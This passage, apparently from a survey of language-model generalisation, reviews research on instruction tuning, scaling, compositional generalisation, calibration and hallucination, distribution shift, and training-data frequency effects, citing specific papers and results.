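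GPT-3 extended the comparison to eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, scores rose steadily with size when the prompt contained only an instruction, and faster when it contained examples. On analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, the largest model got 65.2% right with examples, more than ten points above the 13-billion-parameter version. College applicants averaged 57%. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at learning from a prompt, though they could also just be better at recognising a familiar task. (Later experiments trace this ability partly to the diversity of the training data.)

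### Holding out whole groups of tasks

Instruction tuning let developers control at least the fine-tuning data. They fine-tune a model on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction, and test it on tasks they left out. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters and counted a dataset as unseen only if their model, FLAN, had not trained on any dataset from its cluster. When they tested whether FLAN could tell if one sentence follows from another, they also removed paraphrasing from the training data because the two tasks are so similar.

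FLAN had 137 billion parameters and beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model's prompt included examples. Adding task clusters to the fine-tuning generally improved scores on the held-out clusters. Models fine-tuned on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions did much worse on unseen tasks.

Wei and colleagues then repeated the procedure at five model sizes. Instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it at 8 billion and below. They suggest that the small models used up their capacity on the roughly 40 training tasks, while the large ones had enough left over to learn to follow instructions in general. If this held generally, it would be strong evidence that cross-task generalisation requires scale.

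The size at which instruction tuning starts to help seems to depend on the training recipe. Sanh and colleagues ran an experiment similar to FLAN at almost the same time, with a model called T0. They left four kinds of task out of the tuning entirely and checked that the test data had not leaked in through pretraining. With 11 billion parameters, T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, and even a 3-billion-parameter version improved with the tuning. They suggest two possible reasons why their results differ from FLAN's. T0's instructions were more varied, and it began from a model pretrained mainly to fill in missing words, which often prepares a model for fine-tuning better than next-word prediction does.

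Much of the gain from instruction tuning may come from making existing abilities easier to call on. That would still help users, but it is weaker evidence that the model has acquired a new ability. FLAN beat the model it started from on only three of seven tasks that amount to finishing a sentence or paragraph, where an instruction adds little. T0 did badly at first on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short description, but its median score rose from 33.7% to 57.9% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from the prompt.

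In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) varied both the number of tasks and the size of the model. They fine-tuned five sizes of T5, a family of Google models, on between 8 and more than 1,800 tasks. Performance on MMLU, which they had left out of the tuning, rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks. Only the smallest model did best with fewer than the full set of tasks. Adding tasks eventually hurt performance on the tasks the models had trained on, but it hurt larger models less, which fits Wei and colleagues' idea about capacity.

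Tuning data made a large difference when model size was fixed at 3 billion parameters. The same starting model scored from 35.6% to 50.3% on MMLU, depending on which public collection of tasks it was tuned on. The lowest score came from a collection of over 1,500 tasks, so the variety and quality of tasks must matter as well as their number. The best version slightly beat OPT-IML-Max, a 175-billion-parameter model that other researchers had tuned on their own collection, which scored 49.1%. This shows that a better combination of design, pretraining and tuning data can make up for a very large difference in size, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tuning data because the models also differed in design and pretraining.

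The standard for "held out" had loosened by then. MMLU was missing from the fine-tuning, but the collection included plenty of other question answering. Under FLAN's rule, MMLU would probably not have counted as unseen. Recipes like Olmo 3's, with instructions already in the pretraining, blur the line further, because leaving a task out of the fine-tuning then reveals little about whether it is new. (Reinforcement learning raises the same problem of transfer in a different form.)

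### What a common factor can and can't show

If training on many tasks builds a general ability, models that are good at one task should tend to be good at others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* measures the strength of this tendency in existing public models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected about 100 of them. For their main analysis, they took 77 models from 21 families that had only been pretrained, and tabulated each model's scores on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other abilities.

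They then summarised the table using a standard method, *principal component analysis*. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from one model to another. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If the models ranked in the same order on every benchmark, with proportional gaps between them, the first component would capture all the variation.

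In the real table, it captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. The first is close to an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming. The 80% is a share of the differences between models, so it doesn't mean that four fifths of what a model does comes from one general ability.

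To connect the components with scale, Ruan and colleagues fitted

S = θ log C + ν

Here S is a model's position on a component, C is its training computation, and θ and ν are constants for each family. Within each family that had a consistent recipe, computation accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the first component. A second formula converts the components into a score on some other task through an S-shaped curve. Their forecasts of emergent abilities use this method. It was also accurate enough to forecast, from simpler benchmarks and less capable models, GPT-4's performance as an agent taking actions over many steps.

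These are good forecasts, but they don't show why the abilities go together. Imagine that learning one task never helps with another, and that a model's score on each benchmark depends only on how many relevant documents it has trained on. Suppose also that the score rises with the logarithm of that number. If a fraction p of a training run's D documents is relevant to a benchmark, the score is

g log(pD) = g log D + g log p

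where g is a constant for that benchmark. If all developers use similar web text, p hardly changes from model to model, and only D does. All the scores then rise together, and one component explains almost all the variation, even though there is no general ability. If some developers add more code, another component for programming appears. Ruan and colleagues' sample does include models trained specifically on code, and their third component looks much like this.

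Shared ability and shared data presumably both contribute, and Ruan and colleagues' formula doesn't remove the effect of data. It lets θ and ν differ between model families because some families get better scores from the same computation, and better training text is one obvious reason. The analysis shows that a model's scores on many tasks are predictable from a few numbers, but separating the effects of ability and data requires experiments that change the training data.

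### New combinations of old skills

New combinations of skills are the sharpest test of cross-task generalisation, because an experimenter can include every skill in training and hold out particular combinations. Researchers call success on such a test *compositional generalisation*. More data alone can't cover every combination, because a thousand skills taken three at a time give about 166 million, and a model that needs to see each one will always miss most of them.

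*Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) tested this by having models translate ordinary sentences into formal commands or database queries. Many of the tests combined familiar words and operations in ways that were missing from the training examples. The models were Google's T5, with 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and three sizes of Google's PaLM, with up to 540 billion.

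The effect of size depended on how the models were adapted to the task. With fine-tuning of all the parameters, larger models generally did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse, though CFQ, one of the four datasets, was an exception. With examples in the prompt instead, performance improved consistently with size, but on most tests the largest model still did worse than a much smaller fine-tuned one. *Prompt tuning*, which leaves the model unchanged and trains only a small set of extra numbers added to its input, benefited more from size than full fine-tuning did.

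One of their examples helps explain the poor results from fine-tuning. The training data had many requests about calendar events and many about an organisation's staff, but only 8, 16 or 32 that involved both. Given "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team", the smallest T5 correctly looked up the members of the user's team, but the 11-billion-parameter version created an event with the subject "Team Meeting". Larger models made fewer errors in the syntax of their outputs, but when fine-tuned they were more likely to stick to the patterns in the training examples. Qiu and colleagues saw no such trend with prompt tuning or with examples in the prompt, so the cause seems to be extensive training on narrow data, not size itself.

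Redhardt, Akram and Schug's *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. The researchers mostly trained simple neural networks on artificial tasks built from a set of *modules*, which are grids of numbers. In each task, a few modules were added together with different weights, and the result was used to turn an input into an output. The network was given the input and a description of the task, and had to produce the right output. Because the tasks were artificial, the researchers could control exactly which combinations of modules the networks were trained on.

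Performance on held-out combinations became almost perfect as the number of training tasks and the size of the network increased. This was true whether a task was described directly, in words or through examples, though some descriptions required a larger network. The number of training tasks needed also grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. With enough data, bigger networks generalised better in these experiments, even though they had more capacity to memorise the training tasks.

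They also proved that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons that grows linearly with the number of modules, while memorising every combination takes exponentially more neurons. Because the general solution is so much simpler, there is reason to expect large networks to find it. But the proof shows only that such a solution exists, and they leave open when training is guaranteed to find it.

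The success depends on the training tasks covering the possibilities well enough. The network cannot learn a module that never appears, and performance dropped noticeably when some modules were rare. It did not drop when a few modules were much more common than the rest, so the cause was too little exposure to the rare modules rather than imbalance itself.

A less obvious condition is that no group of modules may appear only with one another. Suppose someone is trying to work out prices at a restaurant but sees only the totals. Customers have ordered pasta and pizza only with wine or beer, and curry and soup only with tea or coffee. The totals are:

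| | Wine | Beer |
|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 15 | 13 |
| Pizza | 17 | 15 |

Pasta could cost 10 and wine 5, or pasta could cost 8 and wine 7, with the other prices adjusted to match. Both sets of prices fit every total, but they give different prices for pasta with tea. Seeing the same orders a million times or remembering them better would not help. A single bill for pasta with tea would settle all the other combinations. Redhardt and colleagues prove a similar result for their tasks. They show that if the groups stay separate, different rules can produce identical training data and disagree about the combinations left out. In that situation, scale can't identify the right rule.

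This condition also helps reconcile the two studies. Qiu and colleagues mostly made the model larger while keeping the training examples fixed, whereas Redhardt and colleagues also increased the number of training tasks. The requests about both calendars and staff resemble the rare bill that links two menus, and a few dozen of them may be too few. This is only a partial explanation, because the studies differ in many other ways, including the kind of model and the use of pretraining.

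Other experiments suggest that the type of extra data matters. *-CFQ* (2020) fixed the model size and number of training steps and increased the number of training examples on a family of tasks based on CFQ. Errors on new combinations kept falling, but the tests remained difficult at every amount of data. For image models, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) varied the amount of data separately from its diversity. Training on more concepts and more combinations of them helped, but simply adding more images was not enough.

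For language models, scale and data are hardest to separate when it comes to coverage, because a longer training run usually also includes more text that links one subject to another. But the model must still generalise from the combinations it saw to those it didn't, and Redhardt and colleagues' results suggest that more parameters help with that. Nobody has a list of the "modules" in web text, so we don't know how well current training data meets the condition. We would expect large models to be good at unfamiliar combinations of common skills and less reliable when one of the skills is rare.

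A model can learn the parts of a task without being able to combine them. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write plans, which are sequences of actions that reach a goal. It did well on new problems from the domains it had trained on, but produced no valid plans for 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase. Its syntax was correct and it seldom attempted an action when the conditions for it were not met, but it repeated actions in loops or wandered without getting closer to the goal. Both domains come from a public planning competition, so the model may have seen them in pretraining, though not in fine-tuning. The experiment used only one model size, so it does not show whether a larger model would have avoided these failures.

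## Matching the training distribution, errors included

A model can learn mistakes as well as skills from its training data. If it matches its training distribution, its answers to new questions should contain the same pattern of mistakes.

### Mislabelled dogs

*Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) studied this mainly in image classifiers. Suppose someone takes CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, labels 30% of the dogs as cats, and trains a neural network until it reproduces every training label. On new photographs, the network labels about 30% of dogs as cats and labels the other classes normally.

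The network behaves as if it drew a label at random for each dog, with a 30% chance of "cat". The most accurate rule would be to call every dog a dog, since most training dogs have the right label. That rule would do better even if the test labels contained the same share of errors. It would disagree with 30% of the dogs' test labels, while random draws would disagree with 42% (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3).

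In another experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal used only the labels "animal" and "object", and relabelled 30% of the cats as objects. That made only 3% of all labels wrong, and nothing in the data marked which animals were cats. The network still labelled roughly 30% of new cats as objects, and the errors largely did not spread to other animals.

Ordinary generalisation compares a model's average error on training examples with its average error on new ones. Distributional generalisation extends the comparison to a large family of functions T(x, f(x)), each of which takes an input x and the model's output f(x) and returns a number between 0 and 1. For example, T could be 1 when x is a cat and the model calls it an object, and 0 otherwise. Distributional generalisation holds when the average of every T in the family is about the same on training inputs as on new ones. Ordinary generalisation is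 the special case in which the family contains only the error.

*Feature calibration* specifies one such family. Let L be a rule that sorts inputs into groups, such as cats, dogs and ships. L is *distinguishable* if the same kind of model, trained on the same number of examples labelled by group, would put a new input in the right group with probability at least 1 − ε. For any distinguishable L, and any model that fits its training labels exactly, Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that

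(L(x), f(x)) ≈ε (L(x), y)

Here y is the label that x has in the data, whether or not that label is correct. The symbol ≈ε means that the two distributions differ by at most ε in the probability they assign to any set of group-and-label pairs. In the dog example, the pair (dog, "cat") should be about as common in the model's outputs as in the data.

The conjecture describes groups of inputs and predicts little about individual ones. AlexNet, an older image network, correctly classifies only 56.5% of photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but it is right about whether a photograph shows a dog 98.4% of the time. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs, and AlexNet labels 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, although it is wrong about whether a given dog is a terrier around 9% of the time.

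Most of this rests on experiments, because the proofs in *Distributional Generalization* cover only the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. A new dog's nearest neighbour is usually another dog, and 30% of the training dogs are labelled "cat", so the classifier labels about 30% of new dogs "cat" too. The proof assumes that the nearest neighbour of a random new input is distributed roughly like a random draw from the data.

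| Claim | Proved for | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Feature calibration | 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers | Neural networks, decision trees and kernel methods (which compare new inputs with training examples) |
| Two models trained on separate data agree with each other about as often as either is right | 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers, under stronger assumptions | Neural networks, decision trees and kernel methods |
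| Outputs on training inputs and new inputs match even when the model doesn't fit all its labels | No model (the claim is only informal) | One neural network and one kernel method |

Feature calibration fails when many models take a majority vote, because if each model has a 30% chance of calling a particular dog a cat, the vote will almost always be "dog". It also fails when training stops early, because the network hasn't yet fitted the wrong labels. Even then, the network's errors on new photographs follow nearly the same pattern as its errors on the training photographs. The last row of the table is therefore the most relevant to language models, which rarely fit all their text exactly, but it is also the least developed.

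### From labels to text

Some matching of the training distribution is less surprising in a language model than in an image classifier, because the pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those of the text's source.

Even so, a model that perfectly matches a source with one wrong answer in five can be more than 80% accurate, because a user can take its most probable answer every time instead of drawing at random. This removes all the errors if the right answer is the most common one for each question, much as a majority vote would, but the model will always repeat a falsehood that is more common than the truth.

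In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested a weaker kind of matching in real language models. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, among questions where its confidence is 70%, its most common answer is right 70% of the time.

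More than 650 experiments covered trivia and mathematics questions, with models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. *Base models*, which have had only pretraining, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Larger models may know more answers, but size made little difference to calibration, and even models with under a billion parameters did well.

The proposed explanation is that a model with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy could reduce its loss by assigning less probability to its most likely answers, and that pretraining usually makes such easy improvements. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain, but they assume that pretraining makes them. The explanation also requires the model to estimate well, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

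The match gets worse over longer texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's average uncertainty per token while it writes with its loss on human text. The two should be equal if the model is calibrated, but the uncertainty grows as the model writes. Small errors build up because the model in use continues its own text, after being pretrained only to continue human text.

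They tested models from about 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the mismatch shrank only slightly with size on Wikipedia passages and stories. It shrank faster on code. Cao and colleagues suggest that rare tokens throw the model off course. In their simplified theory, the chance of producing a token that appeared only once in training is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

where m is the amount of training data and α measures how steeply token frequencies fall from common to rare. For the code, α was about 1.5, so ten times the data would cut this chance by more than half. For the prose it was close to 1, so extra data would barely help. Three datasets are too few to establish the relationship, but the measurements do show that a model can get better at predicting human text without its own long texts resembling it much more closely.

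Models can also be bad at matching a distribution requested in the prompt. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on artificial sampling problems made 12 models better at this, including on kinds of distribution absent from the fine-tuning.

### How much simple word statistics explain

If models stay close to their training text, simple statistics of that text should predict much of what they do. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tests this on 1,418 snapshots saved during the training of models with three different designs and between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. It predicts the log-probability that each model gave to words in ordinary sentences, none of which were in the training data, using three heuristics: how common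 the word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how close it is in meaning to the rest of the context.

Together the heuristics explained a peak of 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The peak came early in training, when the models mostly follow word frequency. The fit then worsened, most of all for the largest models, although after the first few steps it never fell below 50%. Over the same period, the larger models were overtaking the smaller ones on standard benchmarks.

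Models pick up these statistics in a very regular order. Michaelov and colleagues found the same phases across model designs, datasets and random starting points. But the results give less support to the idea that models stay limited to simple patterns, because the largest models moved furthest from those patterns. The variance that these statistics don't explain may also include much of what matters to users. Near the end of a detective story, word statistics might predict that the next word will be a suspect's name, but probably not which suspect's.

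### Facts that nobody wrote

A model that matches its training distribution can also make mistakes that the data doesn't contain. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that, with high probability,

rate of invented facts ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

The share of facts seen once is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents, each of which contains at most one fact. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities for facts are from their real frequencies, averaged over facts to which the model gives similar probabilities.

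Suppose the training data consists of 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, 2,000 of which concern someone who appears only once. An estimate due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good implies that about 20% of further statements from the same source would be facts missing from the data. A calibrated model therefore assigns about 20% of its probability to unseen statements, but it can't tell which of them are true. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

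The theorem assumes that the training data has no errors, that false statements greatly outnumber true ones, and that nobody could work out the unseen facts from the seen ones. It doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, and it gives no reason to expect a model to make things up about facts that appear many times in its training data. Kalai and Vempala note that most published articles probably appear more than once in the training data, so invented references need another explanation, such as limited model capacity.

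The bound has no term for the number of parameters, so a larger model trained on the same text has the same minimum error rate unless it is less calibrated. More text doesn't necessarily help either, because new text adds facts that appear only once. In many collections with a few common items and many rare ones, the share that appears only once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by changing how often facts were repeated in the training data. They began with very simple models that produce facts about films by predicting each item from the one before. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of invented facts rose from about 0% to about 50%. They also fine-tuned language models on biographies. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which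 makes a model overconfident about them, cut invented facts by up to 40% without any increase in model size. The reduction was significant in six of the eight set-ups.

A sequel, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), extends the argument to other errors, and to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". It starts from the observation that a model that writes statements can also be used to judge them, by accepting any statement whose probability is above a threshold. Writing correctly must then be at least as hard as judging correctly. Given an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, the bound is

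error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − small terms − miscalibration

If no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, a model can't reliably judge whether a birthday is correct, and it can't reliably write correct ones either. Kalai and colleagues note that invented facts are inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" never invents anything, but it isn't calibrated as they define the term.

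### Common falsehoods and larger models

Getting better at predicting text could make a model less truthful on topics where people often write falsehoods. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested this in *TruthfulQA* with 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for humans, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. They chose the questions to expose this problem, so the result may not hold for factual questions in general, but it is what we would expect if larger models were better at imitating popular beliefs.

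A public contest then offered prizes for tasks with inverse scaling, where larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the 11 winners from 99 entries. They attribute only one to models imitating bad patterns in the training data. In that task, the model must reason that if P implies Q, and Q is false, then P is false. In four others, the models seemed to favour text they had memorised over instructions in the prompt. For example, larger models were more likely to correct a typo in a sentence they were asked to repeat. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the remaining six to an easier task that distracts the model, or to misleading examples in the prompt.

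Many of these trends didn't last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the eleven tasks, performance fell with size at first but rose again in still larger models. With one worked example in the prompt, every task showed either this pattern or no clear effect of size. Performance can also improve with size at first and then worsen, as it did on a task where the model should ignore instructions hidden in its input. Results from small models can therefore be misleading even about whether larger models will do better or worse.

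Feature calibration could reconcile these reversals with matching, though none of these experiments tested this. Under this conjecture, a model matches its data within the groups it can distinguish, and a larger model can presumably distinguish more groups. If a model can tell careful writing from careless writing, its error rate on a prompt that resembles an encyclopaedia should be closer to an encyclopaedia's. A larger model could then be more truthful while still matching its training distribution.

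### After post-training

Most people use models that have had post-training, much of which isn't designed to match a distribution of text. Both papers on invented facts reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much worse calibrated afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than the third, which was also trained on preferences between pairs of answers and was clearly miscalibrated. This makes sense because fine-tuning on examples uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, and preference training uses a different kind.

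Instruction tuning also moves a model's long texts away from the training distribution. Cao and colleagues found that it made models less uncertain as they wrote, which helps keep long texts coherent, but increased their loss on human text. In the largest models, the uncertainty became too low.

Step-by-step reasoning can break the match even when the model's parameters stay the same. On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, although it often made up only a modest share of their answers.

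The pretraining text doesn't set a fixed limit on how accurate a finished system can be. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some copied errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But post-training also makes behaviour harder to forecast from the pretraining text alone, because the outputs depend on what the later training rewarded.

Models may still invent facts after post-training partly because benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore one that admits uncertainty. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

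## Performance away from the training distribution

A model can match its training distribution closely and still do badly when the inputs change, such as when a model trained on encyclopaedia articles answers questions about product reviews. The methods for measuring this come from image classification, where researchers usually know exactly what is in the training data.

### Accuracy on the line

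Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 image models and tested them on held-out images from their training collection and on images from elsewhere. Some learned from CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten classes, and then had to classify CIFAR-10.2, a later imitation of it. They did worse on the imitation, but by a very regular amount. When Miller and colleagues plotted one accuracy against the other for 1,060 models, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. (They stretched both axes near 0% and 100%, because accuracy can't pass either limit.)

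The line relating accuracy on familiar images to accuracy on unfamiliar ones held for old methods such as nearest neighbours as well as modern neural networks. Changing a model's size, training it for longer, or giving it anywhere from 1% to 80% of the training images moved it along the line but not off it. A similar line appeared for satellite images, where models trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013 classified pictures from 2016 to 2018. In these experiments, scale improved accuracy on unfamiliar images only as much as the improvement on familiar ones would suggest.

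Some changes of distribution produce no such line. Miller and colleagues also trained models to spot tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals and tested them on samples from a new one. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Researchers therefore have to check for a line for each change of distribution before they use it to forecast.

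*Effective robustness* is a model's height above the line. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define it as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is accuracy on familiar data, acc₂ is accuracy on shifted data, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from acc₁. They give two example models with the accuracies below. Suppose the line predicts shifted accuracies of 69% for the first and 82% for the second.

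| Model | Familiar data | Shifted data | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 69% | +6 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 82% | −6 points |

Model B is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, so a user might still choose it. But its accuracy there is lower than expected from its score on familiar data, while model A's is higher than expected.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Most techniques meant to make models robust did not help with natural changes in the images. Only training on larger and more diverse data helped with several kinds of change, and the gains were small. One model gained 2.1 points after training on 11,000 object classes instead of the usual 1,000. Another gained 1.1 points after training on a Google collection of 300 million images, but a third model trained on the same collection fell slightly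 below the line.

More images of the same kind don't seem to be enough. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that changing the size of a training set while keeping its distribution the same leaves effective robustness unchanged. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from images and captions on the web, lies well above the line for models trained on ImageNet. For image models, then, the amount of data and its composition have different effects. (Loss-to-loss laws apply a similar idea to the losses of language models.)

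### The same test for language models

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) evaluated over 350 language models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. They fine-tuned most of the models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested them on 15 other sets of questions about texts such as Amazon reviews, medical articles and film plots. Most models did much worse on the other sets than on SQuAD. Among models adapted in the same way, the SQuAD score predicted the average score on the other sets.

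Model size had little to do with effective robustness. Awadalla and colleagues compared models within two families, BERT and GPT-2, to control for differences in pretraining data and design. The larger fine-tuned models were no more robust than expected from their SQuAD scores.

Models that answered from a prompt, with or without examples, scored well above what the trend for fine-tuned models predicted from their SQuAD results, a margin called effective robustness. The best fine-tuned model beat the best model using examples in the prompt by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. When the researchers increased the number of fine-tuning examples for GPT models from 16 to 1,024, effective robustness fell.

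This doesn't necessarily mean that prompted models perform better on unfamiliar material. They had not been trained specifically on SQuAD, so they had no special advantage to lose when the questions changed. Their web training text may also have contained many film plots and product reviews. If so, the other question sets were less of a change for them than for a model that had just been trained specifically on Wikipedia passages.

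Predictions can be regular even when the input makes little sense. Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, looked at what small language models predict after an unexpected word. Take the fragment "The children quickly table". One way to continue is with whatever usually follows "table", and another is with whatever usually follows the verb that should have been there. The models' predictions were close to a weighted mixture of the two:

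log p(next word) ≈ a log p(next word, given the last word) + b log p(next word, given the sentence structure) + constant

The pattern appeared in English, Finnish, Mandarin and artificial languages. A fragment like this has no correct continuation, so the pattern shows that behaviour can be predictable outside the training distribution without being correct.

### Common and rare material

It is hard to find material entirely outside the training distribution of a model trained on much of the web, so many researchers have instead measured how performance varies with how often the material appears in the training data.

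Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, did this for arithmetic. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, because its training text is public and they could count how often each number appears in it. Their measure was a performance gap:

Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

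With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right, but its accuracy differed by 77.6 points between problems whose first number was common in the training text and those whose first number was rare. For addition, it got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in the training text, so the gaps were not simply due to numbers missing from it.

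Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, so frequency may not explain the whole gap. The gap almost disappeared when the task was to convert decades into years, which only requires adding a zero to the end. GPT-J seems to have learned that rule well enough that the number's frequency hardly matters.

In image-text models, the relationship has a simple form. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of animal, in the training data of 34 models that classify or generate images. Performance on a concept followed

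score ≈ a + b log(number of training examples of the concept)

If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds five points, the next five points take 10,000 examples and the five after that take 100,000. The relationship held even after the researchers removed the 50 million of 200 million training images that were most similar to the test images and retrained the model, so near-copies of the test images do not fully explain it.

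Because most concepts are rare, improving this way takes a lot of data. Combinations of concepts are rarer still. Uselis and colleagues point out that a collection of 400 million captioned images rarely or never shows something like a melted apple. Udandarao and colleagues tested models on 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake, and the models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. But among the highest-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. Larger models may therefore learn more from a few examples, though these models also differed in their training data.

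Whole tasks can be common or rare too. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of tasks that are about equally hard but not equally common. One pair used a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet, by 13 places in one task and 12 in the other. The shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common on the web. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence beginning "Well, it was not exactly planned" when the shift was 13. With a shift of 12, it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

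GPT-4's accuracy also depended on the probability of the answer. It decoded 51% of ciphers correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. The correct answer in both tasks is the same however likely it is as text, but a model trained to predict text still tends towards likely text.

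Reasoning models, which write out steps before answering, are much less sensitive to how common a task is. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five tasks. It got 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters. The team suspected that the tasks were too easy to show a difference, so they made two of them harder. In the harder sorting task, where every word began with "i", o1 was clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

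Later models do much better at this kind of exact work when they reason. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested arithmetic to 15 significant digits. GPT-5 (2025) got 14.2% of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning. That improvement is about as large as the gaps between common and rare numbers in GPT-J's multiplication, and it came from more computation during use, with no change to the parameters or training data. The test did not separate common numbers from rare ones, so a smaller frequency effect could remain.

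Frequency effects are harder to measure in the newest models because their developers don't publish the training text. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) uses the number of public code repositories as a substitute. It tests five frontier models on problems in programming languages with between 340 and over 60,000 times fewer repositories than Python. These languages also have little practical use and are often awkward for people too, so rarity isn't the only difference. Chess allows a cleaner comparison because the rules are the same in every position. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that general-purpose frontier models are skilled mainly in the kinds of position that their training data probably covers densely. Recent models therefore still depend to some extent on familiar material, at least when they haven't been trained specifically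 on chess.

### Changing the rules

An experimenter can also change one rule of a task while keeping its method the same. In base 10, 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9 it is 63, because one carries at nine instead of ten. Someone who has memorised sums will keep answering 62, but someone who understands addition should be able to adapt.

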